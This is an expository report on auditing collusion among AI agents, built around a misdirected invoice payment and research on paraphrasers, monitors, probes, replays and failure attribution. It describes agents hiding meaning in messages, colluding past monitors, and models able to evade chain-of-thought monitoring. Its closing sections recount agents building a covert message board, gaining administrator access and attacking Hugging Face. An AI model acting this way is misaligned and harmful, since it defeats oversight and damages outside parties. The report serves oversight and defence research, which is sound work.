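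The loan experiments weaken the first explanation of equal scores, since both paraphrasers left codes carried by the meaning almost untouched. Unequal scores could also arise without a code, because the harsher paraphraser damaged one summary in six. But Anwar and colleagues tested only the paraphrasing step and didn't train new models on the results. Loan summaries also allow more choice of content than mathematical reasoning does, so the test may work better on maths.

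Equal scores are still some evidence against a code. Suppose they turn up in 95% of tests on models without a code, and in 60% of tests on models with one, because paraphrasing often misses it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a code should then lower that to a little under 7%. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones, a clean result is less reassuring the more codes the paraphraser misses.

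A sentinel helps to tell a destroyed code from damaged content. A rewrite that damages the content should lower the sentinel's accuracy as well as the receiver's, whereas removing a code lowers only the receiver's. In the loan experiments, the harsh paraphraser cut the gap for the two formatting codes from 52 points to 13 and from 34 to 8. For the codes in the meaning, the gap changed little, from 48 to 42 and from 28 to 30. The sentinel's accuracy on coded summaries varied by no more than 2.7 points throughout, so the falls reflect changes in the receiver's accuracy.

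The roofer's insurer could add paraphrasing to its test by having both copies of the planner read the researcher's old reports in the original and in a paraphrase. If the copy with the memory loses its advantage on the paraphrases, the private meaning was probably in the wording. If it keeps the advantage, the insurer should look at which facts the researcher mentioned or left out.

### Two versions of every message

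A paraphraser creates two versions of each message, the one the sender wrote and the one the receiver got. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, the sender remembered its own wording and the receiver remembered the rewrite. The monitor approved the sender's version before it was rewritten, and no second monitor checked the rewrite. An investigator who asked both agents what a message had said could get different answers even if both agents were honest.

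Suppose the researcher writes that the roofer's bank details are "ready to be checked", and the paraphraser delivers a sentence that says they are "being checked". The planner assumes the check is under way and approves the payment, since the invoice is due that day. If the log holds only the researcher's text, the planner seems to have ignored a clear statement that the check had not begun, and if it holds only the delivered text, the researcher seems to have lied. An auditor with both versions can see that the paraphraser introduced the error.

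The company has to keep both the original message, as evidence of what the researcher agent reported, and the delivered text, as evidence of why the planner acted. The log should link the two and record which model did the rewriting and with what instructions. The company can't rely on recreating the delivered text later by running the paraphraser on the original again, because a model that chooses its words with some randomness may produce a different sentence. The log should also show when a message wasn't delivered because its rewrite failed the checks.

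A paraphraser may remove the researcher's caveat before the message reaches the planner. In the first section's example, the planner had read the caveat, and the software dropped it only from the stored copy. Both failures can leave the same log entry. An auditor who finds only one version of the message, with no note of whether it is the text that was sent, delivered or stored afterwards, can't tell which failure occurred.

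The paraphraser also adds another component that can be at fault. It has a supplier, its updates can change how it rewrites a phrase, and it makes factual errors at a rate that somebody needs to measure. If the planner's supplier runs it, that supplier controls the wording of every report that its own product later cites as a basis for its output.

Paraphrasing also moves the choice among equally good wordings from the sender to the paraphraser, which could in principle use that choice to hide content of its own. A company that installs a paraphraser because it distrusts the agents therefore needs a separate reason to trust the paraphraser. It has little reason to do so if the paraphraser is a copy of the model the agents use, as in the experiments by Dineen and colleagues.

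Keeping both the original and delivered versions of each message makes it easier to search for private meanings. The planner saw only the delivered text, so anything it learned from the researcher's messages must be there. An auditor can therefore ignore any differences between the originals that the paraphraser erased. The remaining differences will often be in which facts a report included and how strongly it stated them, and these are easier to compare with the checks the researcher actually ran than small variations in phrasing are.

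## Monitors of messages, reasoning and internal states

A monitor raises an alarm when something looks like collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that the people in charge did not intend and would not accept. It leaves the messages unchanged, whereas a paraphraser rewrites all of them. Many monitors are language models. The company could have one read the researcher's 9:06 report before the planner acts on it, or read the whole log after the roofer phones. It could also give the monitor more than messages, such as the agents' actions, their written reasoning or the models' internal states.

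### One message or the whole history

A monitor that checks one message at a time, like the one in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, has no basis for flagging "the bank details look in order". The phrase is suspicious only in light of the researcher's earlier reports and checks. Detection is even harder when the work is spread over many agents. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a finding that monitors which check one copy of a model at a time can miss an attack involving several copies, unless the defender knows which copies belong together.

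Reading every message helps a monitor detect collusion, but it may not be enough. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) studied how agents find willing partners for collusion during an ordinary public discussion. Many did so undetected even when the monitor could read the full conversation. The paper concludes that language clear enough for agents to recognise a shared intention may still be too vague for a monitor to act on with confidence.

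Colluding agents sometimes leave little evidence in their messages. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and one that a hidden group wanted. In 57% of the attempts at collusion, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. The researchers also built a monitor that was given every member's public position in every round. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of honest committees, it caught only 5% of the attempts. A better monitor might notice other clues in the wording, but in most attempts it would have no public argument for the group's option to detect.

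After the vote, a rule that checked only for votes for the group's option separated colluding committees from honest ones almost perfectly. An auditor who arrives after a loss can also use that kind of evidence, because the agents have already acted.

### Comparing choices with the alternatives

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to audit agents' actions alongside their conversations. Teams of agents were given jobs with a known scoring formula, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. In the software job, each agent picks at most one task. The team gains points for finished and urgent tasks, and loses points when an agent's skills don't suit its task or when two agents pick the same task.

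Since the formula is known, an auditor can calculate how much better each agent could have done. Let $r_i(x)$ be the part of the score credited to agent $i$ when the team makes the choices $x$. The agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

$$\delta_i(x)=\max_{x_i'}\,r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x).$$

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If two suspected agents have regrets of 0 and 2, and the other four have 3, 4, 4 and 5, the averages are 1 and 4, so the advantage is 3. The pair did better than the others, but possibly only because they chose first.

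The main experiment covered nineteen models. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without hinting that they should collude. They compared these runs with runs of the same problems without the private channel. A language model, GPT-5.4, also rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. In another condition, the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

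With that instruction, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the conversation rating rose by at least one point for 15. Without it, the advantage rose for 11 models, and the rating rose by at least one point for only two. Across the models, the private channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the advantage by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected actions. Chance alone would produce 11 or more rises out of 19 about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues describe these results as a propensity to collude in most models, which is a stronger claim than their significance tests support. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant rise in a longer test, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

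The higher ratings are also open to interpretation. In the message the paper prints as an example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a poster-copying task and suggests that its partner take something else to avoid duplicating work, which most managers would consider teamwork. To check the ratings, three people read 36 of the transcripts. The model's ratings matched their consensus about as well as an individual person's did. But the people agreed with each other much more on whether collusion had occurred (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others (0.51). If an insurer presented such a rating as proof, a supplier could probably respond with a different one.

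Some pairs agreed to collude but then made ordinary choices, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the nineteen models, changes in the rating were not significantly related to changes in the advantage. An auditor who reads only the messages could therefore accuse agents that never carried out their plans and clear others that did damage without discussing it.

To apply the method directly, an auditor needs to know which agents to suspect and how good every alternative would have been. The tests also used short jobs without delayed consequences. Nobody has a formula for scoring a decision to pay a roofer, but the company can still check the planner's past decisions on invoices said to "look in order", as it would when searching for private meanings.

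Nakamura and colleagues also tested two remedies. In the first, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coordination it found on the public one. In 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, this cut the average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The monitor needed access to the private channel. Its instructions also covered any private agreement about who would take which task, and the test didn't measure how often it would interrupt honest pairs. In the second, agents could see a reliable record of a colleague's availability. They accepted false claims about availability in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it. The payment company could similarly let the planner see whether the researcher's account lookup had taken place, instead of relying on a phrase.

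### The chain of thought as a second record

The researcher works out what to do next in its chain of thought before writing to the planner. Its transcript might record that the roofer's bank had not replied, that the invoice was due, and that the report should therefore avoid the word "confirmed", while the message at 9:06 would contain only the result. Schulz and colleagues found that hidden reasoning is harder for models than hidden messaging, so a model that needs many written steps may have to leave them readable. Investigators used agents' reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has said that monitoring the chain of thought helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

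According to the same article, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Their worry seems justified by OpenAI's model card for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says the card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the card in which monitorability means how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it was in earlier models.

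OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but adds that this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. These results are OpenAI's measurements of its own product. For an auditor, a chain of thought that omits the important step is a more likely problem than one that hides it, and decoding cannot recover an omitted step.

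Trade reports give two further reasons for concern. Forkast puts Astra's score for controlling its own chain of thought at 60.9%, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to deceive, but an auditor can no longer assume that the model lacks it. The second reason is the looped Transformer architecture, which passes a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next word. The model can therefore do more of its work without writing anything down, and Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning in Astra. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more cautious about Astra itself, but feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo,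 called for an industry standard on monitorability.

A company that relies on chains of thought should therefore ask its suppliers about monitorability at every model update and record which version wrote each transcript, since clean transcripts from different versions may not deserve the same trust.

### Probes of a model's activations

A monitor can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and writing its next word. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can detect collusion across a group of agents, and introduces a benchmark for this, NARCBench.

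The researchers trained the probes on committees of four agents that voted on a choice between two options. In half of the runs, two members were told to secretly steer the vote and had a private channel for planning. The fifty scenarios covered seventeen fields, from medicine to finance. The probe learned a direction $d$ in activation space that separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent with activations $z$ gets the score $s=z\cdot d$. One group test uses the highest score among the four agents, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Three further tests use other summaries of the scores or compare the activations directly.

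Rose and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{collusion}}>S_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac12P(S_{\text{collusion}}=S_{\text{honest}}).$$

A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The best test scored 1.00 for all four models on committees from fields left out of the training. Rose and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two new sets of runs. The first had six other kinds of task, including code review and stock promotion. The second was a card game in which one player passed the card count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The table gives the range of scores over the five tests.

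| Model | New kinds of task | Hidden signals in a card game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

A secondary account gives a range of 0.60 to 0.86 for scores on new scenarios, narrower than the range in the paper's current figures. The card game is the most encouraging result, because monitors that read only the conversation did badly at it. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no single test was best in every setting. The test that reached 0.99 in the card game with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.48 on the new tasks with Qwen3-32B. Auditors have to choose a test before they know which kind of collusion to expect. Detection was also harder in larger groups. When the two colluders were among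 eight agents instead of four, Qwen's best score on the new tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

Mohsin and Rahman object that the NARCBench probe might have learned to recognise the instruction to collude, because every colluder in the training runs had that instruction and no honest agent did. To test this, they added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The probe could not tell these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46), and a reconstruction of another detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. A new probe trained with refusers as honest examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

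The activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision. When agents could choose whether to join the collusion, a probe trained on their choices still scored 0.73 without the instruction. When the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model, so that no prompt mentioned it, probes detected the colluders with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have partly detected other traces of the training.

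Collusion that nobody asked for is closer to the invoice case, and Rose and colleagues found it much harder to detect. In their task, two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault keeps them from sending enough information to check it. At least one agent improperly approved work in 229 of 480 rounds, but agents stated a collusive reason in only two of those. The best of five tests scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. It isn't clear whether the agents colluded or just judged badly, so the labels may be wrong. A probe would also have no collusive instruction to recognise in a researcher that has drifted into writing "look in order" for unchecked accounts.

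The company would also need help from its suppliers, since customers normally can't see a commercial model's activations. Activations depend on the model's weights and on the text it has read and written, so a supplier that has kept both should be able to recompute them after a loss and run a probe then. The message log alone doesn't contain enough of that text.

### How much an alarm is worth

AUROC doesn't tell a company how many alarms it will have to investigate. That depends on how often the monitor is wrong about honest agents and how rare collusion is. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 involves collusion, and a monitor catches 90% of the colluding exchanges while raising a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. The chance that an alarm is true is

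$$\frac{0.0001\times0.9}{0.0001\times0.9+0.9999\times0.01}\approx\frac{1}{112}.$$

If the company's agents have 10,000 exchanges a day, someone has to review about 101 alarms, of which on average about one is real. After a few weeks of harmless cases, that person will probably stop looking closely. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one honest exchange in 11,000. Rose and colleagues had 36 honest runs of the new tasks and 20 of the card game. Even zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of 8%, so benchmarks of this size can't show that a monitor is ready for live traffic.

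Suppose instead that a failure has occurred, and the insurer has ten suspect logs and good reason to think that one of them involves collusion. About 91% of the same monitor's alarms would then be correct, and a log that it does not flag would have a 1.1% chance of involving collusion.

Weaker monitors can still give useful alarms here, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that agents are not colluding. On the new tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best NARCBench test caught 38% of colluding runs with a 1% false alarm rate. In the insurer's case, an alarm from this test would be right 81% of the time, while a clean result would lower the chance of collusion only from 10% to 6.5%. A clean result from the reader of public positions that caught 5% of attempts would lower it only to 9.6%.

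These figures assume the false-alarm rate stays at 1% on the suspect logs. Logs that precede a loss may contain many urgent requests, errors and unusual wording. Mohsin and Rahman found that a limit on false alarms could fail to hold when the prompts were worded differently. If the rate rose to 10%, the 90% monitor's alarms would be right only half the time.

If a second monitor with the same accuracy also flagged a message, the chance that a live alarm is true would rise from 0.9% (1 in 112) to about 45%, provided the two monitors made their mistakes independently. But two language models that read the same message will often misjudge the same phrase, so the insurer would do better to check an alarm against a different record. For example, if a monitor flags twenty of the researcher's reports, the insurer can check the tool calls behind them to see whether the researcher looked up the accounts.

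## Whether the logged message caused the receiver's action

Suppose the tool calls show that the researcher never looked up the roofer's account, so its 9:06 report was misleading. The insurer still can't conclude that the report caused the loss. The payment agent may have paid only because the invoice was due, as in one of the histories that fit the four log entries. The sentinel comparison doesn't settle this either, because it measures what a receiver can learn from a message, not whether the receiver acted on it.

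### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split communication into two conditions. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages vary with its observations or actions. A receiver shows positive listening if, for some message $m$, it acts differently than it would have on the same observations with an empty message.

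Signalling and listening can each occur without the other. If the researcher chose between "confirmed" and "look in order" at random, and the planner approved only the "confirmed" invoices, the planner would be listening even though the researcher wasn't signalling anything. If the researcher chose its words based on what it had checked, but the planner looked only at due dates, there would be signalling without listening.

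Lowe and colleagues produced the second case by accident. They trained pairs of small neural networks (not language models) on games in which each player's payoff depends on both players' moves, and let the players exchange symbols before moving. When the payoffs changed every round, a player's symbols came to predict its own next move, as if it were announcing its plans. They then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. The link between symbols and moves was about as strong, at 0.198 in the smallest games compared with 0.202 before. The link arose because each player used the same internal layers to choose its move and its symbol. It almost vanished when separate networks made the two choices.

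In the original games, too, changing a symbol had almost no effect on the other player's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. A language model also produces its messages and actions from one network, so an agent's messages can closely match what it does even if other agents ignore them.

### Why a perfect match in the log proves little

Suppose a log covers 1,000 invoices. The planner told the payment agent to pay 900 and hold 100, and the payment agent paid exactly those 900. This match doesn't show that the payment agent followed the instructions. Both agents might use the same rule, approving an invoice when the contractor is on the approved list and the due date has arrived. If the payment agent applied that rule to the accounting system's records, it would pay the same 900 invoices even if it never opened its messages.

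Lowe and colleagues therefore warn that any estimate of a message's influence has to account for everything else that could affect the receiver's action. An auditor could look for invoices where the two explanations predict different actions, such as one that was due but that the planner held back. If the log contains no such invoice, analysing it cannot show which explanation is correct.

A lack of correlation also doesn't show that the receiver ignored the messages. In another example from the same paper, a sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. The payoffs vary randomly between rounds, so the best reply to the same move does too. Over many rounds, the messages and replies are uncorrelated, even though the receiver uses every message.

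### Replaying the receiver with a different message

To test for listening directly, the auditor can rerun the receiver with a different message and leave everything else as it was. Let $x$ be everything else the receiver had that morning, $m$ the original message, $m'$ a replacement and $a$ the action in question. The effect of the original message is

$$E(m,m')=P(a\mid x,m)-P(a\mid x,m').$$

These are probabilities because a language model can act differently on identical input. The auditor estimates them by running each version many times on a test copy of the payment system.

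The choice of replacement matters more than it may seem. The table gives invented results for three payment agents that would all leave the same four log entries. Each figure is the number of payments in 50 runs.

| Message at 9:08 | Agent that waits for instructions | Agent that pays on the due date regardless | Agent that pays on the due date unless told to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 50 | 50 | 50 |
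| No message | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| An instruction about another invoice | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| "Hold this invoice" | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The instruction raised the first agent's chance of paying from 2% to 100%, so it caused the payment in the ordinary sense. The second agent would have paid whatever the message said, or with no message at all. The third agent would also have paid without the instruction, but it was reading its messages, and the planner could have stopped the transfer with a one-line message. An auditor who only tested what happened when the message was deleted would group the third agent with the second.

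The third row replaces the message with an instruction about another invoice, because simply deleting the message can give a misleading result. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so a receiver may go wrong when a message is missing even if the message contained nothing useful. The replacement looks normal and changes only the content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses the same kind of swap on agents that exchange internal states instead of text, to separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of receiving a particular one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays decisions under seven conditions, some of which keep the words and change only which agent they seem to come from.

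The auditor also has to test the earlier link, from the researcher to the planner. Suppose the planner approves the invoice in 45 of 50 replays with the original report, and in 10 of 50 when the report says nobody checked the bank details. The original wording raised the chance of approval from 20% to 90%. If the payment agent waits for instructions, the chance of payment rises by almost as much. If it pays on the due date regardless, the report influenced the planner but did not affect whether the invoice was paid.

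An insurer wants to know whether the report's wording caused the approval on one particular morning, but approval rates can only give a range for how likely that is. In 100 such mornings, the planner would approve 90 times with the original report and 20 times with the franker one. At most 20 of the 90 approvals would have happened with either report, so at least 70 (78%) depended on the wording. With the franker report, the planner would not approve on 80 of the mornings, so at most 80 of the 90 approvals (89%) depended on the wording. More replays would make these figures more precise, but they wouldn't reveal whether the approval on this particular morning depended on the wording.

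### What replays of language models have found

Agents sometimes abandon a correct answer because of another agent's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving agent a task and its own evidence, then showed it another agent's answer, a neutral placeholder, or the same answer with its conclusion reversed. They tested five receivers on five sets of tasks, from database queries to reading comprehension. Among 2,667 tasks that the receiver could solve alone, seeing the other agent's message turned 297 correct answers (11.1%) into wrong ones. In the worst combination of receiver and task set, the rate was 32%.

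The researchers checked 82 of these switches, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. Reversing the message's conclusion also had the expected effect in all eleven combinations tested, lowering accuracy when it made a correct message wrong and raising it when it made a wrong message correct. To rule out random changes in the answer, they compared receivers that saw the message with receivers that got a second attempt without it. On the database queries with GPT-4o mini, 17 answers went from right to wrong with the message, compared with two without it.

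In one example, the receiver cited the correct evidence but still gave the sender's wrong answer. This is a problem for the advice to store a justification with every log entry, because the source an agent cites may not be what determined its answer.

Many messages have no such effect. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, removed messages or shuffled their words and reran the receiver with all other inputs fixed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 5.7% of the original messages had corrected an answer and 1.2% had introduced an error. The other 93% made no difference to whether the answer was right. The rates in the two experiments aren't comparable, since the models and tasks differ, but together they show that we can't assume in general that a message did or did not matter.

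Meng and colleagues also measured the probability that the receiver assigned to each possible answer, which can reveal an influence too weak to change the answer. They then copied selected activations from the run with the message into the run without it. On one set of questions, this reproduced over 96% of the changed answers, which is good evidence that the message affected the answers through those activations. As with probes, the company would usually need the supplier's help to copy activations.

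### Finding the failed step from records alone

Most investigators have a log but no working copy of the system. Research on failure attribution measures how well they can use the log to identify the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where it went wrong. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would turn failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts. This definition describes an intervention, but most methods, including the one in that paper, only use the log to reason about what the intervention would do.

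The usual starting point is the Who&When benchmark (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It records the agents' outputs in 184 failed runs, but not the inputs each agent saw. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tests identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, or about 39, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. If an agent ignores a condition of the task, the fault may lie with that agent or with an earlier one that failed to pass the condition on. A list of outputs shows the order of events but not the input each agent received.

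TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Each record includes the instructions, message history and tool results that an agent received at every step, along with a copy of the system that investigators can rerun. An investigating agent based on GPT-4o, given the correct answer to the task, identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the step where it occurred in 30%. When it saw only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

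In replay, the investigator chose up to three suspect steps, altered the input at each to steer the agent away from the supposed error, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Replay raised the score for steps to 33% and barely changed the score for agents. The gain was probably modest because replay can only test steps the investigator has already chosen.

Early errors were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One. The investigator found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A mistake that causes visible trouble only much later, like the payment to the wrong account, seems likely to be hard to find.

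Another approach examines how each agent used what it received. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) have a model estimate which earlier steps each decision relied on, then audit the most likely handoffs. The audit checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, or merely passed on an existing error. In their example, a program correctly reports that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A map of who relied on whom would link these steps but wouldn't show which one went wrong.

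In tests on four sets of failed runs, using only the dependencies gave mixed results, while adding the audits raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. But Guo and colleagues describe the links as plausible relations, not verified causes. BLADE infers from the text that the planner relied on the researcher's report, and it could infer the same about a payment agent that never reads its messages.

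The table gives the highest step scores in recent work for methods that were not given the correct answer to the task, along with each method's agent score.

| Failed runs | Right step | Right agent | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 55% | 71% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 31% | 59% | Guo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, with replay | 28% | 61% | Chen and colleagues |
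| Who&When Pro, with planted errors | 89% | 85% | Duan and colleagues |

The first result comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), whose method turns the log into a graph of influences and has an agent explore it. Small leads in these tests mean little, and this method and BLADE differ by only about one run on each part of Who&When. Wang, Wu and colleagues report higher scores for agents, about 77% on both parts, but when Bakish's team ran their released code with Claude Opus 5, it reached 64% on the first part and 52% on the second.

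Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in about 39% of the Who&When runs from the raw log alone, and in about 47% with the graph method. An investigator with a current model and an ordinary log will therefore do much better than the original 13%, but will still pick the wrong step more than half the time.

The last row of the table is the least relevant to a real loss. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple text classifier on labelled failures. It did very well on Who&When Pro, where researchers had inserted the errors, but found only 27% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally. Similarly, decisions that BLADE's audits flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step 60% of the time in planted failures from Magentic-One, but only 12% of the time in the natural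 failures of Who&When.

A correct answer in these tests means only that the method agreed with human annotators. On TraceElephant, before the three annotators discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 would be perfect. They also followed a different rule from the one that picks the earliest decisive error. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they placed the failure at that later step. If the planner's job includes checking reports, the planner would be at fault for the roofer's payment under this rule, and the researcher would be at fault under the earliest-error rule. The two rules can give different answers even when the facts are clear, and neither settles who is legally responsible.

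### What can go wrong with a replay

A few replays may give the wrong answer by chance. If the payment agent makes no payment in ten runs without the instruction, its true rate of paying could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. With fifty runs and still no payment, that upper limit falls to 6%. Auditors can't always remove the randomness. Bakish and colleagues could not change the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Variation also builds up as a run continues, which is one reason Chen and colleagues watched only three steps after each change.

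If the supplier has updated the receiver's model since the transfer, this test has the same problem as the sentinel test. The auditor should first replay the original message and check whether the receiver repeats the logged action. If it doesn't, the other runs are little evidence of what caused the transfer that morning. A match is still limited evidence, because both versions might pay when the planner tells them to, even if only the old one would also have paid without an instruction. The auditor can't check for that difference because the log contains no run without the message.

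Missing inputs can spoil a replay in the same way. By the time anyone investigates, the roofer has probably given the company the right account number, so a payment agent that looks up the contractor file during the replay will pay the roofer correctly. A fair test requires each tool to return what it returned at 9:09. Chen and colleagues captured this kind of information by placing a program between the agents and the model to record every request and response. A company can do that on its own only for agents it runs.

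Joint causes remain a problem even with perfect records. Suppose the researcher wrongly reported that the bank details looked in order, and the payment agent's supplier had also set the agent to pay on the due date with or without an instruction. If the auditor corrects only the report, the planner doesn't give the instruction, but the payment agent pays anyway. If the auditor corrects only the setting, the planner still gives the instruction and the payment agent follows it. Correcting either error alone doesn't prevent the loss, so by the usual definition neither is decisive, and the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error can't be applied.

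The auditor would find the answer only by correcting both at once. Meng and colleagues' method for choosing useful messages does something similar during training by running the receiver with every combination of the available messages. Four messages have 16 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so in a long log the auditor has to decide in advance which messages to suspect.

Two causes can also both be necessary. Suppose the planner approved the invoice only because payment was due that day and the researcher had written that the details "look in order". Changing either one would have stopped the transfer, so replays would show a 100% effect for the due date and a 100% effect for the researcher's wording. These add up to 200%, so an insurer can't treat them as shares of the €48,000.

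## Coordination outside the log or without messages

An auditor can replay a receiver with a different message only if there is a message to change. When the planner put a new account number in the contractor file, no agent sent a message about it, so the log did not meet the third premise, completeness. In 2026 the same thing happened on a much larger scale at OpenAI, among agents that should have had no contact.

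### Notes in a software repository

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated environments. Many of these environments shared one repository of software packages, from which agents could install the programs they needed. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used this repository to leave each other messages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

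OpenAI has an official tool that lets its models exchange messages when they share a job. These agents had separate jobs and used the repository instead. A log of the official tool would have shown no contact between them, even if every entry in it was accurate.

In early July OpenAI rebuilt the repository after an outage, without the old notes. By 8 July agents had a new board running, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board's main part by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

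The contact was concentrated in runs that were going badly. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An auditor who checked a few runs at random would mostly have seen agents working on other tasks, with less reason to look for help.

### Who noticed the board

Several people at OpenAI knew about the board before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

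The agents' traffic brought the repository down on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the repository offline. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders still did not know that the board existed or how much the contact between agents mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably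 investigating the same incident.

These alerts came from security tools that detected unusual traffic, an outage and odd use of accounts, not from a record of messages. The responders found the agents' communication while investigating something else. In June, two weeks before the attack, they had correct evidence that isolated agents were in contact, but they seem to have treated it as a detail of a network problem. A more complete log would have helped only if someone had been responsible for asking why these agents were communicating.

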